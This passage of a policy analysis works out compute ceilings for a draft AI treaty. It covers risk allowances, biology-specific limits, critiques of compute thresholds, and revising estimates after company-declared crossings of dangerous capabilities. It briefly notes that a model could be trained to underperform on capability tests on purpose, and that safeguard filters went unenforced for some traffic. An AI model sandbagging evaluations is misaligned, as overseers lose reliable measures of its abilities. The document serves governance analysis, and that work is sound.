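In this example, biological uplift is the capability most likely to appear first, and an error in its median moves the ceiling about twenty times as far as the same error for automated AI research. But doubling the uncertainty about automated AI research moves the ceiling as much as that error in the biological uplift median. An analyst with a limited budget should therefore first study the capability with the lowest estimate and any capability that is poorly understood, and only then the correlation between capabilities. Here, a larger laboratory trial with novices would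 be more useful than another study of how benchmark scores correlate.

The 5% is a political choice. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries set such limits. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

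Those figures are rates, with each flight-hour adding a new risk. The 5% for a training ceiling is instead the probability we assign to the onset compute being below the ceiling, which is a fixed fact we don't know. If it is below, anyone with the right methods can repeatedly reach the onset compute without exceeding the ceiling.

Copying the nuclear figure would also produce an absurdly low ceiling. For a single capability with a median of 10^26 FLOP and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, a one-in-a-million chance corresponds to about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, which about nine A100 chips could perform in a week at their rated speed. Nobody has evidence about the shape of the distribution that far from its median. Koessler and colleagues recommend using limits on estimated risk to inform decisions about AI, but not to determine them, because the estimates are still unreliable.

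### When the first crossing is the wrong target

A ceiling based on the first crossing treats all four capabilities as equally bad. If they aren't, the parties may care more about expected harm:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + p₄h₄

Here p_i is the chance that capability *i* is reachable below the ceiling, and h_i is the average harm if it is. This average has to account for how many people would misuse the capability and how well society could defend itself. If the harms add up, correlation between them doesn't change the expected total, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the parts are correlated.

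The next table applies this to the staggered case, with invented harms in arbitrary units.

| Capability | Chance of being reachable at 10^24 FLOP | Harm if reachable | Expected harm at 10^24 FLOP | Expected harm at 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological uplift | 15.9% | 10 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Cyber offence | 6.7% | 5 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Autonomous replication | 2.3% | 50 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Automated AI research | 0.6% | 500 | 3.10 | 0.12 |
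| Total | | | 6.16 | 0.44 |

*All figures are invented or follow from invented figures. Totals were calculated before rounding.*

With a correlation of 0.5, biological uplift has a 62% chance of being the first dangerous capability to appear, and automated AI research has only a 3% chance. But at a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, automated AI research accounts for half of the expected harm. Lowering the ceiling to 10^23 FLOP cuts the total expected harm by a factor of about 14 and makes biological uplift the largest contributor, with half of what remains. Because the distributions are equally wide, lowering the ceiling reduces the chance of reaching a capability by the largest factor for the one with the highest median.

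Harms may not be additive. A system that can both hack and replicate could do much more harm than two systems with one ability each. Suppose two capabilities each have a 5% chance of being reachable and each cause 10 units of harm, with 20 more units if both are reachable. Expected harm is 1.05 units if they are independent and 2 units if they are perfectly correlated. Higher correlation therefore raises expected harm, although it lowers the chance that at least one capability is reachable.

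If the first crossing does nearly all the damage, expected harm is roughly the chance of at least one crossing multiplied by that damage, so the first crossing is the right target. It is also the right target if the parties consider any crossing intolerable, or if a crossing can't be undone.

Scher and colleagues design their agreement around harm of this kind. They think humanity could probably survive most catastrophes from AI used as a tool, such as by terrorists, but not a system capable of permanently disempowering people. They also argue for stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Automated AI research is also hard to undo, since the better algorithms it produces would remain after the system that found them was shut down.

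Cyber offence is the weakest case for an absolute limit, because defenders can repair software and may eventually be able to secure all critical systems. Scher and colleagues reply that there could still be a period when models can break into systems that nobody has yet secured. Whether that period is tolerable depends on the expected harm, and so on how long it lasts and what attackers can reach. The parties could reasonably set a strict limit on the chance of any irreversible crossing and a separate limit on the expected harm from other crossings. Each limit would give a compute ceiling, and the lower ceiling would apply.

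### Separate limits for separate domains

A single ceiling has to be low enough to prevent the most dangerous use of compute, so it also forbids many harmless uses. The alternative is to set different limits for different kinds of model. In October 2023, the United States took this approach to reporting in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). Developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The order did not ban any models, and President Trump revoked it when he took office in 2025.

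The lower limit, 10^23 operations, was close to the amount of compute biologists were already using. Epoch AI reviewed the field soon after the order and found one model above the limit and more than a dozen within a factor of ten of it.

Epoch AI also pointed out that the word "primarily" creates a gap. The language model Galactica-120B took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and learned partly from large biological databases, but most of its data were not biological, so the lower limit probably didn't apply. A much larger model could also avoid that limit. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically learns from about ten trillion tokens, which could include all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences. Assuming an average of 200 letters per sequence and one token per letter, the proteins would make up 14% of the data. The developer would then use about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP on proteins, fourteen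 times the biological limit, without having to report the model.

A better rule would count the operations that a developer spends on biological data, whatever else the model learns from. Inspectors would need to see the data to check this. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, warns that it may be technically difficult to verify how much biological data went into a model, and that nobody knows how much would make a model trained on mixed data dangerous. MIRI's draft already lets inspectors see the training data for monitored runs, so access is less of a problem there.

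The draft itself varies its limits in the other direction, by allowing its technical body to authorise exceptions to the general ceiling for activities such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations. Exempt runs can exceed the ceiling under supervision, and smaller ones are assured of approval. The United States and China could each veto an exemption.

Some biological models would need an exemption. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* gives the training compute of the genome model Evo 2 as 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the draft's ceiling. But a medical purpose is poor evidence of safety. The law journal article describes how researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. It produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. An exemption for medical technology could cover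 the kind of model that the US order placed under a stricter limit, so the technical body would have to judge each model by its data and outputs.

The draft's separate post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is about 2.5% of the compute originally used to train a model like DeepSeek-R1. Heim and Koessler put typical fine-tuning at around 1%, so the limit would allow most ordinary fine-tuning and block large upgrades. It would not prevent small, targeted changes, such as restoring the viral knowledge that researchers had withheld from a protein model, which took about 1/4,000 of the compute the limit allows.

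### Sharing out a risk allowance

With several limits, the parties have to decide how to divide the total risk among them. The simplest safe method is to give each limit a share, with the shares adding up to no more than the total. By the Boole–Fréchet inequality, the chance of at least one crossing then stays within the total, however the crossings depend on one another.

Suppose the total is 5%. General models could reach the four capabilities of the level case, each with a median of 10^26 FLOP. Specialised biological models could reach a fifth capability, the design of a more dangerous pathogen, with a median of 10^25 FLOP. Each standard deviation is one order of magnitude. The last column of the table uses Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster their agreement leaves unmonitored, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP.

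| Share for general models | Share for biological models | General limit (FLOP) | Biological limit (FLOP) | Days for 16 H100 chips to reach the biological limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ceiling for both | | 1.7 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 125 |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 80 |
| 4% | 1% | 4.7 × 10^23 | 4.7 × 10^22 | 34 |
| 4.5% | 0.5% | 5.2 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^22 | 19 |

*The risk figures and limits are invented or follow from invented figures.*

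Splitting the 5% into 4% for general models and 1% for biology nearly triples the compute available for general models, but makes the biological limit 3.6 times lower than the single ceiling. Moving another half a percentage point from biology to general models raises the general limit by only about 10% and cuts the biological limit almost in half.

The best split depends on what people lose under each limit. At that split, a little extra risk would bring the same benefit under either limit. If a small increase in the biological limit would do more good than the general compute it displaces, the parties should move some of the allowance to biology. A lower biological limit would mean real losses, because protein models are useful for medicine and Epoch AI's review found that they had benefited greatly from more compute. But a lower general limit would probably mean larger losses, because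 general models have far more users.

A fixed limit also affects more runs over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the number rising faster every year. This growth would mainly add paperwork under a reporting rule, but a ban would mean forgoing the uses of those models, and the pressure to weaken the agreement would grow with their number.

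Low limits are hard to check. MIRI's team notes that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 on 1,000. In the table, 16 unmonitored chips could reach the 4.7 × 10^22 limit in about five weeks, but they would need nearly a year to reach the general limit in the same row. Scher and colleagues say the technical body might have to reduce the permitted cluster to eight chips, but that would only double the time needed, and small clusters are already hard to find.

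A strict biological limit could look safe but be nearly unenforceable. If the parties can't check compliance, they shouldn't count the full reduction in risk that they would get if everyone complied. An analyst can account for this by adding the chance that someone trains above the limit undetected, in a run large enough to produce the dangerous capability.

### The objection that compute is too crude

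All of this assumes that training compute is a useful indicator of danger. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that it is useful enough. She calls existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and notes that none of the policies that adopted 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP justified the figure.

Her main evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. This comparison overstates the problem for a compute ceiling, because a small model trained on much more text can use as much training compute as a large one. But she is right that better data and training methods keep changing what a given amount of compute can achieve, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale.

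Heim and Koessler accept much of this. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If each were 0.9 (an invented figure) and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, and compute would account for only a little over half of the variation in risk.

Run-time computing further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warns that a model trained below a threshold might become as powerful as one above it if users let it compute for long enough. A rule could count run-time computing too, but then a model's status would depend on how people use it. Ord suggests that a second, lower training threshold might keep the approach workable.

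The objection is strong against fine distinctions. Analysts place the thresholds using models whose training compute they often know only to within a factor of two, so the gap between 10^23.36 and 10^23.21 FLOP means nothing in practice, and a treaty could just as well use 2 × 10^23 for both. The two limits in the US order differ by a factor of a thousand, which is more than such errors could account for, but their exact values were still a guess.

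The objection that compute is a poor guide to danger is weaker when applied to having a ceiling at all. If compute is a poor guide, the distributions should be wider, which lowers the ceiling. With a median of 10^26 FLOP, doubling the standard deviation from one order of magnitude to two lowers the 5% ceiling for a single capability from 2.3 × 10^24 to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen unmonitored H100 chips could reach that in just over five weeks. A weak link between compute and danger is therefore a reason for more caution, and for other tools once the ceiling is too low to enforce.

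*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds because there may be no other workable proxy until governments can evaluate AI systems well. It adds that if a threshold only triggers registration, the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. This defence doesn't apply to a ban, and the paper itself argues that rules restricting what developers may do with a model need careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators can change.

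Heim and Koessler recommend pairing crude measures with mild requirements and setting higher thresholds for stricter rules. A very low compute ceiling goes against that advice. Its defenders have to argue that a dangerous model would be much worse than the loss of many safe ones, and that regulators would discover the danger too late if they waited for test results.

One compromise is to use compute to select runs for closer scrutiny within a wide band, as MIRI's draft does between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and to ban only runs above that band. The parties could raise the top of the band if they trusted capability tests more, but it is hard to prove by testing that a model lacks an ability, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests on purpose. A useful addition would be a provision like the one in the EU's AI Act that lets the European Commission apply the Act's stricter rules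 to a model below the compute threshold if the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above it.

For biology, controlling the data is probably the better supplement. Hopkins proposes that the US government choose which biological models to evaluate by looking at their training data, generality and links to other models, as well as their compute. She also supports tiered access to the most dangerous data. Scientists already accept a similar control on influenza data, since the GISAID database verifies users' identities before they can see the sequences. Such controls can work for models too small for any compute limit to catch, provided the dangerous data aren't already public.

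## Revising the estimate after one threshold is crossed

Negotiators have to choose a ceiling before anyone knows which dangerous capability will appear first, or at what training compute. Once one has appeared, an analyst knows more about how much compute it requires and, if the thresholds are correlated, about how much the other three require. Correlation lowers the chance that at least one capability is reachable below the ceiling, but it also means that if one appears early, the others are more likely to appear early too.

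### What one crossing reveals about the others

In the staggered case, the invented median onset compute is 10^25 FLOP for biological uplift and 10^26.5 for automated AI research, and every distribution has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Suppose the correlation between any two thresholds is 0.6, and the analyst learns that biological uplift needs exactly 10^24 FLOP, one order of magnitude below its median. In the normal model, she revises the other three thresholds with two formulas:

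new median = old median − correlation × shortfall

new standard deviation = old standard deviation × √(1 − correlation²)

The shortfall is how far biological uplift's true onset was below its median, here one order of magnitude. The other medians each fall by 0.6 orders of magnitude, and the standard deviations shrink to √0.64, or 0.8. The median for automated AI research is now 10^25.9 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP was 1.5 standard deviations below the old median but is only 1.125 below the new one, so the chance that automated AI research needs less compute than that rises from 6.7% to about 13%.

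An analyst will rarely learn the exact figure, because a passed test gives only an upper bound. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP passes, biological onset is at least one order of magnitude below its median, and on average about 1.53 orders below. The average for each of the other thresholds then falls by 0.6 × 1.53, or about 0.92 orders of magnitude, and the chance for automated AI research rises to 24%.

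| Correlation | Before the crossing | Biological onset is exactly 10^24 FLOP | Biological onset is 10^24 FLOP or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.3 | 6.7% | 10% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 6.7% | 13% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 6.7% | 12% | 33% |

*Chance that automated AI research needs less than 10^25 FLOP. All figures are invented or follow from invented figures.*

If the thresholds are uncorrelated, she learns nothing about the others. When she knows the exact onset, the chance falls slightly as the correlation rises from 0.6 to 0.8, because a stronger correlation also narrows the estimate for automated AI research around its new median of 10^25.7.

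Learning the exact compute at which one capability appears can lower the chance for another. If biological uplift first appears at 10^25 FLOP, its median estimate, the medians for the other capabilities stay the same but their distributions narrow. At a correlation of 0.6, the chance for automated AI research then falls from 6.7% to 3%. If we know only that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP passed, the chance rises to 12%, because biological uplift might need far less compute.

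To recalculate the ceiling, she should first take biological uplift off the list. Otherwise the chance of at least one crossing is 100% at every ceiling above its onset compute, so she can't use it to choose between those ceilings. If she knows only that biological onset was no higher than 10^24 FLOP, she can reuse the earlier simulation and discard every run in which it was higher. If she knows the exact figure, she should lower the correlation among the remaining three from 0.6 to 0.6 / 1.6, or 0.375, because knowing the figure removes some of the uncertainty they shared.

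Suppose the parties tolerate a 5% chance that any of the remaining three capabilities is reachable, whatever the dependence between them. Before the crossing, the ceiling was about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the biological onset is known to be exactly 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling falls to about 3 × 10^23, a smaller drop than in the medians because the distributions are narrower. If only the upper bound on the onset is known, the ceiling falls to about 1.2 × 10^23.

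### Why crossings come to light late

Testers usually discover a capability some time after it has become reachable. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this delay by placing all dangers on one scale and taking the highest level that any test has detected. That level is a lower bound on how dangerous a model really is. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that testers have noticed the crossing of a threshold is

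1 − e^(−k × distance past the threshold)

where *k* measures how sensitive the tests are. Suppose distance is in orders of magnitude of training compute and *k* is 2 (an invented figure). The chance is zero for a model exactly at the threshold, 63% for one half an order above it, and 86% for one a full order above.

To get a warning in time, testers have to look for something easier than the dangerous event. An early version of Anthropic's policy included a sixfold scaling buffer for this purpose. Under the same invented sensitivity, tests aimed at a level six times lower would give a warning by the time the threshold is crossed in 79% of cases. But in October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques.

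### The record of declared crossings

Companies have announced several crossings or possible crossings, and their exact wording affects how much an analyst should revise the estimate. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic first applied stricter safeguards against biological and similar weapons to a model in May 2025. Anthropic's policy required these safeguards for any model that had reached the threshold or that the company had not shown to be far enough below it. Anthropic later explained that it "could no longer confidently rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would help people who had a basic scientific background.

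OpenAI made a similar decision about cyber offence. In November 2025, it judged that its newest coding model did not reach the High level but expected models to do so "in the near future". About three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced the first model the company would treat as High. The model had passed all three of OpenAI's warning tests, which the company considers necessary but not sufficient for the High level. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, omitted this caveat when he called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026).

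The later entries include Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for new ones CB-2.

| Date | Developer and model | Capability | Status and wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Biological uplift | Not ruled out: "We have not yet determined whether" it needs the stricter safeguards |
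| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber offence, High | Not ruled out: "we cannot rule out the possibility" |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Biological uplift, High | Treated as met, as for other recent models: "treated as High capability on biology" |
| 10 February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated AI research | Not met, but ruling it out "is becoming increasingly difficult" |
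| August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cyber offence, Critical | Not ruled out |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cyber offence, Critical | Met |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Known weapons | Treated as met: "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities" |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | New weapons | Not met: "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, the company as a whole | Automated AI research | Met, based on future models and its overall rate of progress |

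All of these declarations come from companies. Government testers such as AISI and CAISI have published results, which can inform a declaration but aren't declarations themselves. The declarations don't cover autonomous replication because none of the three leading US developers has a threshold for it.

The CB-1 judgement is less certain than the summary of the Mythos 5.1 document suggests. Later in the document, Anthropic writes that it is hard to be fully confident and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having the capability. The two entries for automated AI research refer to different thresholds. The one that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet concerned automating entry-level research work, whereas the one in force in November concerned doubling the rate of progress. An analyst therefore has to match each declaration to the version of the policy that applied at the time.

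Outsiders dispute Anthropic's judgements on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects to the decision that the newest model falls short of the threshold, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. An estimate so close to the twofold threshold doesn't settle whether the company has crossed it. If outsiders confirmed that one of these models had crossed the threshold, and it was among the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, this would give the first numerical upper bound on the training compute at which automated AI research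 appears.

An analyst should treat "cannot rule out" as weaker evidence than a confirmed pass. Suppose a company says it cannot rule out biological uplift from a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. In the staggered case, there was a 15.9% chance that this much compute was enough. Assume, again with invented figures, that the company would certainly say this if the compute was enough, and would say it 30% of the time if it wasn't. The chance that 10^24 FLOP is enough then rises to 39%. With a correlation of 0.6, the chance that automated AI research needs less than 10^25 FLOP rises from 6.7% to about 11%, compared with 24% after a confirmed pass.

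### What a ceiling still guards against

After a first crossing, a ceiling on training compute can still keep the capability from spreading. The dangerous model may exist at only one or two companies, which can control who uses it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), for example, describes one underlying model offered in two forms. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A ceiling can prevent other developers from training an equivalent model without safeguards, at least until methods improve. If the first model to cross took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the ceiling is 10^24, methods have to become thirty times more efficient before an equivalent model fits under it. That takes about three years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, but only about a year and a half if it falls ninefold.

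The ceiling does not restrict access to the model that has already crossed the threshold. MIRI's draft treaty lets people keep using existing models, including those above its ceiling, so the parties would need other controls on access. Those controls can fail. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from about 50,000 contractors between May 2025 and April 2026.

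Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving governments the power to block or deter dangerous deployments. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. An open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 could be exempt because its pre-training may have taken only about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

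A compute ceiling can also guard against crossing the remaining thresholds. In the invented example, crossing the biological threshold early is a reason to lower the ceiling rather than abandon it, particularly if automated AI research would do much more harm.

The parties may also want to prevent a higher level of the capability that has already appeared. For example, a model that can replace the world's leading specialists almost certainly takes more compute to train than one that can help a graduate make a known weapon. Once the lower level has been reached, the analyst can replace it on the list with the higher one. She should give the two levels a high correlation, because much of what makes a model good at the lower level also helps with the higher one.

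The time between levels can be short. It took OpenAI less than seven months to go from being unable to rule out High in cyber offence to declaring that Critical had been met. But in biology, Anthropic still judged in November 2026 that the higher threshold had not been crossed, about 18 months after it first applied the stricter safeguards. For Mythos 5.1, it based this conclusion on weaknesses such as a lack of novel ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

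MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on that model, points out that most of the case depends on exercises with human participants. Mowshowitz agrees that the newest model probably falls short, but wants Anthropic to specify what result would count as a crossing and doubts that its methods would reveal one in advance. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. If testers wait until a model reaches the lower level before they build tests for the higher one, they may miss the higher one.

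### Whether today's models are already dangerous

MIRI believes that frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense", by which it means superintelligence or some other unacceptable danger. It distinguishes a ceiling meant to prevent anyone from ever training such an AI from one meant to prevent any advance beyond current models, which might appeal to people worried about losing their jobs. MIRI wants the first kind, and recommends staying below the frontier only because it doesn't know how far above the frontier the unacceptable level lies. On this view, the agreement still serves its purpose after a model is declared to have crossed a threshold in biology or cyber offence.

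One argument against this position is that it is out of date, because MIRI made the judgement when DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b were near the frontier, and OpenAI has since declared a Critical cyber capability. METR's findings challenge the position more directly because automated research could bring superintelligence closer. MIRI also worries that governments would struggle to enforce limits on such research if many people had AI systems capable of it.

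Reports of misuse are weaker evidence that a threshold has been crossed. In September 2026, The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quoted Andrew Weber, a security specialist, who called Anthropic's findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI. But WDBO reports that none of the cases in Anthropic's report involved its newest and strongest models, except for one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic considered its 2025 models well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, though it could no longer be certain about its current ones. The cases therefore show that people with dangerous aims are trying to use AI, which raises the expected harm if a threshold is crossed, but they don't show that this has happened.

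MIRI's position is still defensible for superintelligence, but much less so for all four capabilities. An agreement meant to cover all four shouldn't assume that the first threshold has yet to be crossed.

### Signs that the estimate has failed

The clearest case for changing the model itself, as well as its medians, is a crossing far below the stated range. The analyst should first check whether the event meets the definition and whether someone has undercounted the compute. If the event qualifies and the compute figure is right, her distribution was probably too narrow. Suppose she gave a 90% chance that the right standard deviation was one order of magnitude and a 10% chance that it was two. An onset three orders below the median is about 15 times as likely under the wider distribution, so her confidence in the wider one should rise from 10% to 62%. An onset only one order below would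 slightly favour the narrower distribution.

If several capabilities appeared at once, all with less compute than expected, that would suggest the thresholds move together more than she had assumed. In the earlier comparison, each capability had a 1% chance of being reachable. If one was reachable, a specific second one had a 13% chance of being reachable too in the normal model and a 50% chance in the breakthrough model. Seeing both would therefore increase the odds of a common breakthrough over the normal model nearly fourfold. She should raise the shared uncertainty or add such a breakthrough to the simulation. Undercounted compute could produce the same pattern, since it would make all the model's capabilities seem to come early. This is a likely explanation if the model was distilled from a much stronger one.

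If a specialised model is the first to cross the threshold, the probability given to the specialised route is the assumption to revise. The median estimates for cyber offence and automated AI research can stay roughly where they were if the developer trained the model from scratch on biological data, but they should fall if the model was developed from a general one.

She should also watch for general models that design better specialised models than experts can. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that a model trained by Claude Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, outperformed a model recently published in *Science* despite being 100 times smaller. One result in one field doesn't establish a trend, but if similar results follow in dangerous fields, she should lower her estimate of the onset compute for specialised routes and tie it more closely to progress in general models.

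If the capabilities appear in an unexpected order, she would have to revise the estimate differently. In the staggered case with a correlation of 0.5, automated AI research had only a 3% chance of appearing first. If it did appear first, she would have to lower its median or widen its distribution. She should also assume a faster yearly fall in the compute needed for the other three.

The estimate can also be too cautious. If models trained with far more compute than the median estimate keep failing a test, the median is probably too low, and the parties might be able to raise the ceiling. Before they do, they should give outside testers enough time, tools and run-time compute to try to make those models pass.
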